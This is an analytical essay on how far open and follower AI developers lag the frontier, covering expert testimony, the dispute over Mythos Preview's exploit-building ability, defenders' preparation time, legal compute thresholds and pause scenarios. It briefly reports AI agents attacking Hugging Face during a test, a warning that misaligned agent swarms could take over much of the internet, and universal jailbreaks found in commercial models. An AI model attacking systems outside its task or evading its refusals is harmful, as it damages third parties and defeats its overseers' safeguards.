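Many people don't use the best models available to them. Academic researchers, for example, often test models months behind the best ones they could pay for. It is therefore more useful to ask which models a speaker has tested, how recently and on what tasks than who employs them. An insider's testimony can also be weak if it concerns a competitor's model they haven't tested.

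### Observation, theory and forecasts

Early access to a model helps a lot with some claims about risk and hardly at all with others:

| Kind of claim | Example | What a sound judgement requires | Value of early access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a model does now | Mythos Preview can build working exploits | tests of that model | high |
| Why models behave as they do | trial-and-error training encourages cheating | controlled experiments, many of which work on weaker models | moderate |
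| Where a trend is going | AI may soon build its own successor | a record of past models and a reason to extend it | moderate |
| What governments should do | the US should help develop ways to slow AI down | knowledge of law, diplomacy and incentives | low |
| How society will cope | hospitals adapt more slowly than criminals | knowledge of hospitals and criminals | low |

In Goldman's strong sense, an expert knows many truths about a field and can use them to answer new questions. He also describes a weaker sense, which requires only knowing the existing evidence and what the main researchers make of it. Someone at a small developer can be an expert in the weaker sense on the published evidence about AI risk. An insider at a leading developer has the advantage of seeing unpublished evidence, which is large for the newest models and small for, say, the theory of why training might produce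 a deceptive model.

Old experience can still mislead people about current abilities. The size of the error is easy to estimate for METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete:

current horizon ÷ older model's horizon = 2^(months behind ÷ doubling time in months)

If time horizons double every four months, someone used to a model eight months behind has missed two doublings, so the current horizon is four times as long. If their model can manage three-hour tasks, they would have to imagine one that can manage 12-hour tasks. The table also gives the error for a doubling time of 5.5 months, Mozilla's estimate for closed models.

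| Distance behind the frontier | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (the best open model in December 2026) | 1.7 times | 1.5 times |
| 8 months | 4 times | 2.7 times |
| 19 months (Meta in April 2026) | 27 times | 11 times |

Anyone who knows the trend can correct for this error without using a newer model. The person with the three-hour model only has to multiply by four. The trend is also uncertain enough to mislead insiders. If a researcher at a leading developer assumes a doubling time of four months when the true figure is 5.5, the researcher will expect horizons to grow eightfold in a year instead of 4.5-fold, overstating the future horizon by a factor of 1.8. That is slightly more than the error from being three months behind today.

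The trend has other limits. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with clear answers, so horizons may grow at a different rate in biology or office work. Horizons are usually measured at a 50% success rate, which is far too low for many uses. Testers can't measure a horizon well once it exceeds their longest tasks. A horizon four times as long doesn't mean four times the danger, because harm depends on which tasks people or models attempt and what obstacles they face.

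### Reasons to alarm and reasons to reassure

Both leaders and followers have reasons to slant what they say about risk. A warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises the model, and critics have accused Anthropic of fearmongering about Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. Rules adopted in response to a warning may also burden competitors. When Anthropic stated its position on open-weight models in July 2026, Dario Amodei warned of cyberattacks and biological attacks and called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation. Such a crackdown would protect Anthropic's business whether or not it made anyone safer. Simon Willison, a software developer who quotes the statement on his blog, also notes Anthropic's claim that it has never advocated a ban on open weights.

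Followers have the opposite incentive. A company that gives away its weights or builds products on cheap models benefits if customers and governments believe that such models are safe and nearly as good as the best. AISLE competes with Anthropic's approach to finding software flaws, so it gains if people think that Mythos Preview is nothing special. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* reports, based on LinkedIn, that AISLE is advised by Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert who called the Mythos announcement marketing hype.

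Leading developers can also gain from reassurance, since customers and regulators may turn against a company that admits its models are out of control. METR judged that one of Anthropic's risk reports didn't adequately support its conclusion. Security companies can profit from alarm about a follower's model, as Frontier might have when its founder called Kimi K3 "a very good hacking model". AI safety organisations raise money from people who worry about AI, so they also have an interest in alarm.

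Interests can distort a whole literature even if nobody lies. Goldman cites Friedberg and colleagues, who found in 1999 that 38% of non-profit-funded studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug company funding. (Companies may also have chosen to study more promising drugs, so bias needn't explain the whole difference.)

How much to discount a speaker with a stake in the matter depends on how likely that speaker would be to say the same thing if it were false. Suppose a developer would raise the alarm 90% of the time if its model were dangerous and 60% of the time if it weren't. The alarm multiplies the odds of danger by only 1.5. If the developer would raise a false alarm only 10% of the time, the same warning multiplies the odds by nine. The same calculation applies to a follower's assurance that its model is harmless.

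A statement is more informative when it goes against the speaker's interest. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark (2026) wrote that Chinese companies were starting to close the gap at the frontier, although he co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3. His remark that Kimi K3 also showed some brittleness deserves more caution because it serves his company's interest.

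### The dispute over Mythos Preview

The argument over Mythos Preview is a good test of how much people can learn without access to the best model. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and restricted access because, it said, the model had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and could build sophisticated exploits. If cheaper models could already do the same, the restriction would achieve little.

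Fort tested this on two of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, one in the FreeBSD operating system and a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system. He gave eight small or cheap models the faulty piece of code and some information about it, and asked what was wrong. All eight found the FreeBSD flaw, including one that uses 3.6 billion parameters per token and costs $0.11 per million tokens. Only one fully explained the OpenBSD flaw, and Kimi K2 came close.

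Fort concluded that the advantage in this work comes from the system built around a model to pick out suspicious code and check the results. He said explicitly that his tests did not show small models finding and exploiting the flaws on their own.

After publication, a reader, Chase Brower, pointed out that one of the models reported a flaw in the FreeBSD code even after it was fixed. Fort then ran six models three times each on both versions. They reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but also in 12 of the 18 runs on the fixed code. A report from these models therefore multiplies the odds of a real flaw by only 1.5. If one piece of code in a thousand had such a flaw, a scan with that error rate would produce about 670 false alarms for each real finding. One model made no mistakes, but three runs on the fixed code are too few to rely on, because a model with a 50% false alarm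 rate would pass all three one time in eight.

Semgrep, another security company, replied with its own experiment in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It ran five models eight times on each flaw: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus. It first gave the models the whole file, then just the faulty function.

| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
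|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | the faulty function, with context and a hint about the OpenBSD flaw | all 8 models found it | 1 of 8 fully explained it |
| Semgrep | the whole file | no complete answer in 40 attempts | no complete answer in 40 attempts |
| Semgrep | the faulty function | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 gave a largely correct answer every time | no model gave the full answer reliably |

The two experiments agree more than might be expected from the argument around them. Semgrep's models did much better once someone had narrowed the search, and Fort tested his models only on code that he had already isolated. In both experiments, the OpenBSD flaw was harder than the FreeBSD flaw, which Anthropic had itself described as relatively straightforward. The disagreement is about how easily a system without Mythos Preview can narrow the search. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*,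 AISLE later built such a system, which rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw with cheap models such as GPT-5.4 nano, but AISLE did not claim that it had rediscovered the OpenBSD flaw.

Semgrep's test has weaknesses too. A model that finds a flaw in 10% of attempts has a 43% chance of missing it in eight attempts, and Semgrep accepts that running a cheap model ten times could still make financial sense. Neither company ran Mythos Preview on the same test, so these results don't directly measure its advantage. Semgrep sells code scanning products, and its researchers admit that their conclusion in favour of combining AI with conventional scanning was "not unwelcome" to the company.

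Neither experiment tested the claim that mattered most for Anthropic's decision, that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into working exploits. Fort only asked models how they would do this. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* reports that on ExploitBench, Mythos Preview achieved the most serious outcome on 16 to 18 of the 41 flaws, and GPT-5.5 on one or two. These results are strong evidence of a real advance, and testers could get them only with access to the model.

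Results from real software are mixed. In April 2026, Firefox's developers fixed 423 security flaws, more than in the previous 15 months combined, and attributed 271 of them to Mythos Preview. A concentrated search with another good model would also have raised the total, though it is unclear by how much. In curl, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw, and Stenberg concluded that the hype was "primarily marketing". But curl is heavily checked and does a fairly narrow job, so there was probably less to find.

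Fort objected to the review in the comments on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, arguing that it confused his small experiments with AISLE's actual record, which he lays out in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*. A tracking project at UC Berkeley ranks AISLE first in three of its eight categories for discovering unknown flaws, ahead of Google and Anthropic. That record shows a company could do excellent work without Mythos Preview. It is weaker evidence of what small models can do, because AISLE has used a range of models, including Anthropic's.

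On balance, the sceptics were right that finding serious flaws didn't require Mythos Preview, but wrong if they meant that it offered nothing new, since it had a large lead in building exploits. Some also claimed more than Fort's evidence supported. Schneier (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, wrote that AISLE had reproduced Mythos Preview's results with a smaller model and that "lots of models could have done the same thing" as OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack. The first claim is true of one showcase flaw. Kimi K3's weak results on ExploitBench cast doubt on the second, though better software around the model might have improved them.

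Access to the model didn't determine people's opinions of it either. Stenberg had seen what Mythos Preview found in his code and was among its harshest critics, while the review, which relied on other people's tests, was more balanced.

### Goldman's five tests

Most people can't judge a dispute like this one on its technical merits. Goldman suggests five kinds of evidence a layperson can use instead: the experts' arguments, credentials, interests and track records, and how many other experts agree with them.

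A layperson who understands an argument can judge it directly. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argued that AI's abilities have risen smoothly even as public opinion about them has fluctuated. Anyone can check this against public test scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index shows a clear long-run rise, but "smooth" overstates how steady it was, since no model beat GPT-4 for almost a year and progress later became more than twice as fast. Amodei also claims in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI now writes most of the code at major AI companies, but outsiders have to take much of that on trust.

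Goldman thinks people who can't judge the technical points themselves can reasonably look at who answers objections and who doesn't. Fort does well on this test, since he credited Brower's objection, ran the extra test and published results that were bad for most of his models. Goldman warns that quick, polished answers are a much poorer guide, because speakers can learn to give them through coaching.

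**Agreement.** Ten experts who agree are more convincing than one only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Let H be the claim, and let X and Y stand for two experts' each saying that H is true. The strength of their combined evidence is

P(X and Y | H) ÷ P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) ÷ P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) ÷ P(Y | X, not H)]

The last bracket measures how much the second expert's testimony adds. If Y is just as likely to repeat X's view when it is false as when it is true, the bracket equals one and Y adds nothing. Suppose each expert is three times as likely to assert H if it is true as if it is false. Ten independent experts asserting H would multiply its odds by about 59,000, but one expert and nine who repeat the claim whether or not it is true would multiply them by three.

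This matters for the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which employees of leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signatures at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later counted 1,324. The signers include Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools are for slowing down if that ever becomes necessary, so signing the letter doesn't imply that it already is.

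The signatures are far from independent. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter (Zvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*), which made signing easier for their staff. The count also leaves out employees who saw the letter and chose not to sign. Still, the signers work for competing companies and many have seen different internal models, so the letter is stronger evidence than a statement from one company.

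The signers' position in the industry lends more weight to some parts of the statement than to others. They say that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and few people are better placed to know what those companies believe. They also concede that nobody can predict exactly how much this would speed up progress. Their request to Washington is a policy proposal, and training AI models gives them no special authority on international agreements.

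The number of sceptics should also carry less weight. Schneier, Gary Marcus, Cal Newport and at least two other commentators cited Fort's experiment against Anthropic's claims. If that experiment was their main reason, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the experiment itself. Similarly, the press reports and Khanna's letter about Kimi K3 go back to a single company's account.

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because established experts award them. A senior post at OpenAI or Anthropic is good evidence that someone can build advanced models, as Schneier's reputation and Stenberg's years of work on curl are that they understand software security. But no institution certifies skill at forecasting AI's effects on society, so credentials are weak evidence for anyone's broad predictions, including Amodei's warning of civilisation-level damage in Axios' *Behind the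 Curtain* (2026).

Both sides have an interest in the debate, so comparing their interests can't by itself show which side to believe. Amodei and Pachocki work for companies that would benefit if governments treated their models as uniquely powerful. Altman told reporters that pacing AI is in everyone's interest, but pacing could also spare OpenAI from slowing down alone. On the other side, Fort sells an alternative to the model he criticised.

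Goldman thinks experts' track records may be a layperson's best guide to whom to trust, because claims that only experts can judge today may become easy for anyone to check later. His example is a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130. Few people can check that prediction now, but anyone in the city on the day will be able to see whether it was right.

Some claims about AI will become checkable this way. In the January essay, as quoted on Glenn Lockwood's website, Amodei wrote that AI may be only one or two years away from building its next generation autonomously. That means between January 2027 and January 2028, so it is too early to judge the forecast. The word "may" also makes it hard to refute, though a clear success by 2028 would count in his favour.

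Other forecasts can already be partly checked. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who later joined OpenAI, predicted that other countries would have models like Mythos Preview within a year or two. After only four months, Z.ai's own tests put GLM-5.3 close to Mythos Preview in building exploits. If those results hold up, Ball underestimated the followers' pace. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, the technology chief of the testing company AiEnsured, overestimated their pace when he told NDTV in July that there would soon be no gap, although he gave no date for "soon". The best open model was still about three months behind in December.

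So few forecasts have been settled that neither side's track record should decide the matter. Working at a leading developer is a good reason to give more weight to someone's claims about what the newest models can do, until outsiders can test those models themselves. It is a much weaker reason to give more weight to their forecasts, and hardly a reason at all to favor their views on policy.

### What followers know best

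Followers and their customers often know more than the leaders about why people choose cheaper models. Price is a large part of the reason. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) warns that a British ban on Chinese open-weight models would most hurt companies that can't afford the largest American developers' fees. It also cites an estimate from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that about 80% of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones. The firm has a stake in the question because it invests in start-ups, but even a much lower share would mean many companies rely on models that no American developer supervises.

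Moonshot could see this demand directly. Its annual recurring revenue rose from about $200 million in April 2026 to $300 million in June, according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV cites. Less than two days after releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it was running out of computing capacity. People who know such figures are well placed to judge how quickly businesses will adopt a model once it is good and cheap enough, which benchmark scores don't measure.

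Sales figures cover only part of an open-weight model's spread, because people can pass on copies and run them privately, as AISI points out. Even the model's maker therefore doesn't know everything people do with it. Hosting companies, developers who retrain the weights, and organisations that come under attack each know some of the rest.

Some of these people have experience that a leading developer would struggle to get from its own customers. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it, so its staff know something about how useful an open model is in an emergency. Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. Companies that run open models can add it as a safeguard. Mistral says it performs as well as models seven times its size, but this claim needs independent testing.

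The people who run these models also have blind spots. A hosting company sees only its own customers, and someone who wants to misuse a model can avoid hosts by running it privately. A defender may see an attack without learning which model the attacker used. Evidence from hosts and defenders is therefore much stronger on ordinary use, costs and the safeguards companies switch on than on deliberate misuse, which the people who know most about it have good reason to hide.

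## What the lag implies for preparation, regulation and slowing down

Policy arguments often treat the lag as time in which defenders can fix software before attackers get the best models, or in which a leading developer can slow down without losing first place. Lawmakers also use the lag to decide which developers are far enough behind to leave unregulated. Each of these uses needs a different lag figure, and people often choose the wrong one.

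### Time for defenders

AISI calls the gap between open and closed models a preparation time, because defenders with the best closed models can strengthen their systems before the same hacking skills become available without safeguards. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner describes a broader version that she calls an adaptation buffer. It starts when people can clearly forecast what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI, which may be before any model can do it.

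The buffer closes because training gets cheaper. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) separate two effects of better training methods. More developers can afford a model of a given ability (the access effect), and every developer gets a better model for the same money (the performance effect). In their example, the developer that spends the most on compute reaches a dangerous capability first. By the time a developer with a moderate budget reaches it, the biggest spender has a substantially better model.

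Defenders with the leader's newest model may therefore still have an advantage over attackers who use the follower's. Toner thinks this works to some extent in some cases, but somebody has to build the defences and get people to use them, and that takes time:

time to spare = lag − (time to notice + time to gain access + time to write fixes + time to install them)

Suppose a software company takes five and a half months to respond to a new model that threatens its product: two weeks to notice the threat, two months to get access to the model, one month to find and fix flaws, and two months for most customers to install the fixes.

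| Lag | Months to spare after a two-month wait for access | Months to spare with immediate access |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 months | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 12 months | 6.5 | 8.5 |

The fixes arrive six weeks too late if the lag is four months and ten weeks early if it is eight. Immediate access helps the company as much as two more months of lag would, and governments and developers can probably arrange access more easily than they can hold back every follower.

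The steps in this example are assumptions, but the wait for access is realistic. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. On 4 June, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that a growing list of financial firms was gaining access to it. Around 28 August, Z.ai released the open weights of GLM-5.3, which may match Mythos Preview in building exploits. If Z.ai's test result is right, the preparation time for that skill was about 143 days. A bank that got access on 4 June had about 85 days left, too few to complete the steps in the example above.

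Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, said in June that open models might be only five to seven months behind, according to Figueiredo. Counting from Mythos Preview's announcement, they would have caught up in September at the earliest. GLM-5.3 came out slightly before then, so even the low end of an expert's range isn't a safe deadline.

### Defenders without access

But defenders without access to the best model may gain nothing from the delay. AISI's own definition covers only defenders who have that access. A hospital can't scan its systems with a model it isn't allowed to use, so it may not start preparing until attackers have a similar model too.

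The hospital can still benefit from other people's access. Firefox's developers fixed hundreds of flaws with the help of Mythos Preview, and anyone who updated the browser got the fixes. But publishing a fix also reveals the flaw to attackers. GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's fixes into working exploits before users had received them, so the time to install a fix matters as much as the time to write it. In The Next Web's report, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI similarly says that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

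Many preparations don't require a frontier model. Toner suggests warning the operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure about likely attacks, and planning how the economy would recover from a large one. For biological threats, her examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring disease outbreaks. She presents these as a sketch, since she isn't an expert in either field. The objection is strongest for organisations with unusual software of their own and nobody to fix it, and much weaker for those that mainly use common products and keep them up to date.

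Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer, which are to delay the spread of a capability, for example by keeping new models private for a while, or to forecast the capability earlier. Forecasting matters more for biology, because nobody can develop broad vaccines or build new factories for them in four months, and probably not in 12. Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. She based this partly on OpenAI's warning, in its safety report on Deep Research, that its models were close to giving meaningful help.

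She doesn't claim that the buffer will always be long enough. Someone may discover a technique that suddenly makes already released models much better at hacking, which would eliminate the lag. Several new threats could also arrive at once. She is much less confident that societies can adapt to AI systems that act against people's wishes, because they have no experience with machines more capable than their makers. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly treats adaptation as a complement to controls on what models can do, not a replacement for them.

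Defenders need to know how long a follower will take to reach today's best model in one dangerous skill. AISI's figure of four to seven months is for the right skill, cybersecurity, but it measures a past lag. AISI concludes from it that defenders have a short window before today's frontier skills spread. The window may well be short, but a past lag can't show how short. A lag from a general index is an even weaker guide, because the index may contain little cybersecurity.

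The relevant lag also depends on the attacker, since someone with only a home computer may have to wait much longer than a criminal group that can rent a cluster of chips.

### Legal thresholds

Laws on advanced AI need some way to decide which developers they cover. A direct test of how dangerous each model is would be expensive and open to dispute, so lawmakers have mostly used training compute and revenue. These are the main thresholds in three laws:

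| Law | Training compute | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | more than 10²⁵ FLOP | none |
| California's SB 53 | more than 10²⁶ FLOP | more than $500 million a year for the fullest duties |
| New York's RAISE Act | more than 10²⁶ FLOP | more than $500 million a year |

EU law presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold poses a systemic risk, and requires its developer to assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk. In California, every developer above the compute threshold has to publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only those that also exceed the revenue threshold have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York adopted similar thresholds in December 2025, when the governor and legislators agreed to amend the RAISE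 Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

A follower can fall below all of these thresholds, as DeepSeek-R1 did. Its training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half of the EU's threshold and a twenty-fifth of the American ones, yet it matched OpenAI's o1-preview within months.

Newer models use more compute, so whether followers can match them while staying below the thresholds depends on how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls. Suppose a leading developer uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train the first model with some dangerous capability. The table shows how much compute a follower would need to match it later, at two of the rates of improvement discussed earlier.

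| Follower's lag | Compute needed falls 3-fold a year | Compute needed falls 16-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 2.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 8 months | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 7.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 12 months | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |

At the slower rate, the follower is still above the American thresholds after a year. At the faster rate, it drops below them after about seven months but is still above the EU's. The longer the follower takes, the less compute it needs and the more likely it is to fall outside the law, even though its model is just as dangerous as the original.

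Toner explains this problem by distinguishing two kinds of policy target. A frontier target covers whatever models are best at the time, and these need enormous amounts of compute. A fixed-capability target covers a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, and models need less compute to reach it every year. A compute threshold works for the first kind of target but gradually stops working for the second. Lowering the threshold each year would keep the ability covered, but the law would then apply to more and more developers, most of whose models would have nothing to do with power grids.

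Revenue is an even poorer guide to capability. Moonshot makes the best open model in the world, but its annual recurring revenue, about $300 million in June 2026 according to NDTV, is below the $500 million threshold. Amazon is far above it, yet its best open model is about three months further behind. A good reason to have a revenue threshold is that it shows which companies can afford to comply, but it does little to identify whose models could do harm.

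Laws also take a long time to come into force. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, more than 18 months before it takes effect. A developer that stays 12 months behind the leaders would match the best models of June 2025 more than six months before the law takes effect. Even a 12-month lag is too short for legislators to wait for a capability to appear and then write a law about it, and a four-month lag leaves them even less time.

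### Whether to exempt smaller developers

The simplest reason to exempt smaller developers is cost. Qian notes that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, so a compliance team of the same size would take up twenty times the share of its workforce. Heavy fixed costs could leave the field to a few rich companies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance work, even though Anthropic would gain from burdens on its competitors. It also suggests that one risk analysis could cover a whole category of models, so developers wouldn't need a new one for each release.

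A follower can also argue that it adds little risk, because someone else's model already has the same abilities. Leading developers use this argument too. Anthropic's policy allows the company to justify going ahead partly on the grounds that other developers' systems already pose similar risks, an approach it calls marginal risk analysis. If that reasoning plays a major role in a decision, Anthropic's board and the trust that helps govern the company have to approve the risk report. But every developer can point to another one, which could leave nobody taking responsibility for the total risk.

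For a follower with open weights, the argument is also often false. A closed model that refuses to help with an attack doesn't give the public the same ability as an open model that agrees. GLM-5.2, which refused none of SaferAI's hacking and biology tasks, was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on them. The Next Web adds that Z.ai had published no safety framework for the model, a document explaining which risks it tests for and what it would do if it found them. Z.ai's two-week delay to strengthen GLM-5.3's safeguards was an improvement, but anyone with the weights can undo that work.

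One developer's record is weak evidence about followers in general, and size doesn't guarantee good safeguards. The testing group FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's refusals on almost any subject, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google and xAI can still correct these models because they are closed, but nobody can recall open weights once they are released. The White House's voluntary review of frontier models for cybersecurity risks reportedly leaves out open models, so it misses the releases where prior testing would matter most.

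There is therefore a good case for exempting small developers from expensive duties, such as hosting a team of outside evaluators, but a weak one for exempting them from a test of dangerous capabilities if they plan to publish the weights of a model near last year's frontier. Regulators could reduce the cost by running the test themselves, as AISI and CAISI already do for some open models. A university that trains a small model far from the frontier would need only a quick check. It remains unclear how California or New York could enforce its rules against a developer in Beijing, but either state could still apply rules to American companies that host that developer's models.

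For a regulator, the relevant lag is the time until a model below the legal thresholds has a particular dangerous capability. A model eight months behind may be able to do everything that worried regulators eight months ago, so some people are wrong to call smaller developers harmless because they are months behind. Most small developers are much further behind than the best open model, which trails by three or four months, so its lag is a poor reason to regulate all of them, though some people cite it as one.

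### Spending a lead on caution

A clear lead gives a developer time to be careful. If its nearest competitor is six months behind, it can spend three months on extra safety work and still be first. Anthropic adopted a version of this idea in Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which made its promise to delay depend on competitors. Until February 2026, its policy was not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did.

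The promise applies if Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In version 3.0, a model counted as highly capable if it could replace large, elite research groups, or enormously speed up their work, in fields such as weapons or AI itself. For AI research, the test was whether the model could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic then has to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risks. This requirement holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead."

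The policy doesn't say how many months count as a significant lead. Anthropic might sometimes have to wait if the required lead were four months, but almost never if it were 12. The condition also depends on Anthropic's own belief about its lead, and according to the policy, the company will often lack the information to know whether the condition applies. Anthropic also promises that if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will match or exceed them, and delay until it does.

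Anthropic's first promise concerns its lead over its nearest competitor, not over Chinese or open models. In early December 2026 OpenAI was so close behind that it is hard to see how Anthropic could have clear evidence that OpenAI wouldn't soon catch up. So the promise probably wouldn't require a delay now, even if every open-weight developer were a year behind.

Anthropic says it made the change because, if one careful developer stops, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes another justification. The old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because admitting it could trigger a very expensive response. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone who pushed for the change says that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but accepts that the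 company had given people the impression of a binding promise to pause.

That is a reasonable account of the incentives, but the change also makes the policy much less useful as a restraint. If a company promises to wait only when nobody else is close, the promise restrains it least when the race is closest, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

### How much time pacing needs

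In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) applies similar reasoning to the whole American industry, arguing that its companies can't slow by more than their lead over China without letting Chinese projects pull ahead. By pacing he means giving developers time to make their models safe and evaluators time to confirm it, not halting training. He proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states.

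Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, but the American lead over China is much shorter than that by every recent estimate. Even a 12-month lead would cover only the low end of what he wants, and using all of it would leave the two countries level. His plan therefore needs either a longer lead or an agreement with China. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he wants tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment, which he believes could widen the lead over the next three to five years. He thinks a broad agreement to slow AI development would be much harder to reach, because each side would have an enormous incentive to cheat.

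David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, draws the opposite conclusion from the short lead. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, he argued that the United States must not slow AI down with excessive regulation, NDTV reported. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes him saying on another occasion that America is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts."

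He is right that restraint has greater disadvantages when a rival is close. But Kimi K3 was still months behind on general measures when it came out, so it didn't show that the lead had gone. And "every month counts" would rule out slowing down even with a lead of 12 or 20 months, so the argument doesn't depend on the size of the lead. The people in Washington who couldn't tell Qian how large a lead would be enough had the same problem. She thinks the obstacle is partly psychological, because people respond to each sign of Chinese strength without asking whether it affects the frontier. One such sign is that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into computing.

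### A six-month pause

Suppose the leader stops improving its models for six months, and the best follower is four months behind. If the follower keeps its usual pace, it catches up after four months and is two months ahead when the leader starts again.

A follower gains less from the pause if it depends on the leader's outputs. It can still learn from the models that the leader released before the pause, so it might still catch up in four months. After that it has nobody to copy, and if it then moves at half its usual speed, it will be one month ahead at the end instead of two. If the leader also withdraws its models from sale at the start, the follower may slow to half speed immediately. It then makes three months of progress in six, and the leader is still one month ahead.

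| Lag before the pause | Leader's lead afterwards if the follower keeps its pace | If the follower slows only after catching up | If the follower slows at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | −2 months | −1 month | 1 month |
| 8 months | 2 months | 2 months | 5 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | 6 months | 9 months |

Of the three lags, only the four-month one is short enough for the leader to lose first place during a six-month pause. With a lag of eight or 12 months, the follower's dependence matters less, because the leader keeps some of its lead however dependent the follower is.

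The table also shows the limit of what one careful developer can achieve. If the best follower keeps its pace and takes no precautions, a pause by the leader can delay a dangerous capability by at most the length of the lag. Amodei wrote in September that within six to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over much of the internet. If the best follower was four months behind, an American company that refused to build such agents would delay the danger by four months before someone else built them.

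Half speed is only an assumption, and there is little evidence on how much followers would slow. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* draws on an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts, which alone should put them about 13 months ahead. The actual gap is about half that, and the think tank attributes the 6.5-month difference to distillation. ChinaTalk thinks followers may gain slightly more than this from the leaders, because they can also buy training data and practice tasks cheaply a few months after the leaders paid for them.

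If that is right, losing the leaders' help would gradually double the followers' lag. But the estimate is based on little evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1, and it is about how far behind a follower would end up, not how fast it would advance during a pause. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its newer defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. That would make the last column of the table more realistic, although Anthropic expects people to find ways round the defences.

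A leader could also keep building and only delay its releases. If a follower four months behind then slowed to half speed, the leader's private lead would grow to seven months after six months, even as its public lead shrank. ChinaTalk concludes that delayed releases would probably preserve the true American lead and might widen it. But they wouldn't slow the development of new capabilities or prevent accidents inside the companies, such as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any release.

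### The lead in computing power

A leader that loses its lead may be able to regain it. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the real American advantage is in computing power, by a ratio of about nine to one. (A different figure, 16 to one, compares the leading developers' access to AI compute.) He estimates that one leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. This could make its research about 1.9 times as fast, he estimates, if both had equally capable models.

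At that speed, the leader in the first example could catch up in about ten weeks, because it is two months behind when the pause ends and gains 0.9 months on its rival every month. The lag has been fairly steady in recent years, even though a developer that moves 1.9 times as fast should keep pulling away. Copying could explain this, since a follower can keep up with a faster leader by learning from it, but loses that help once it is in front.

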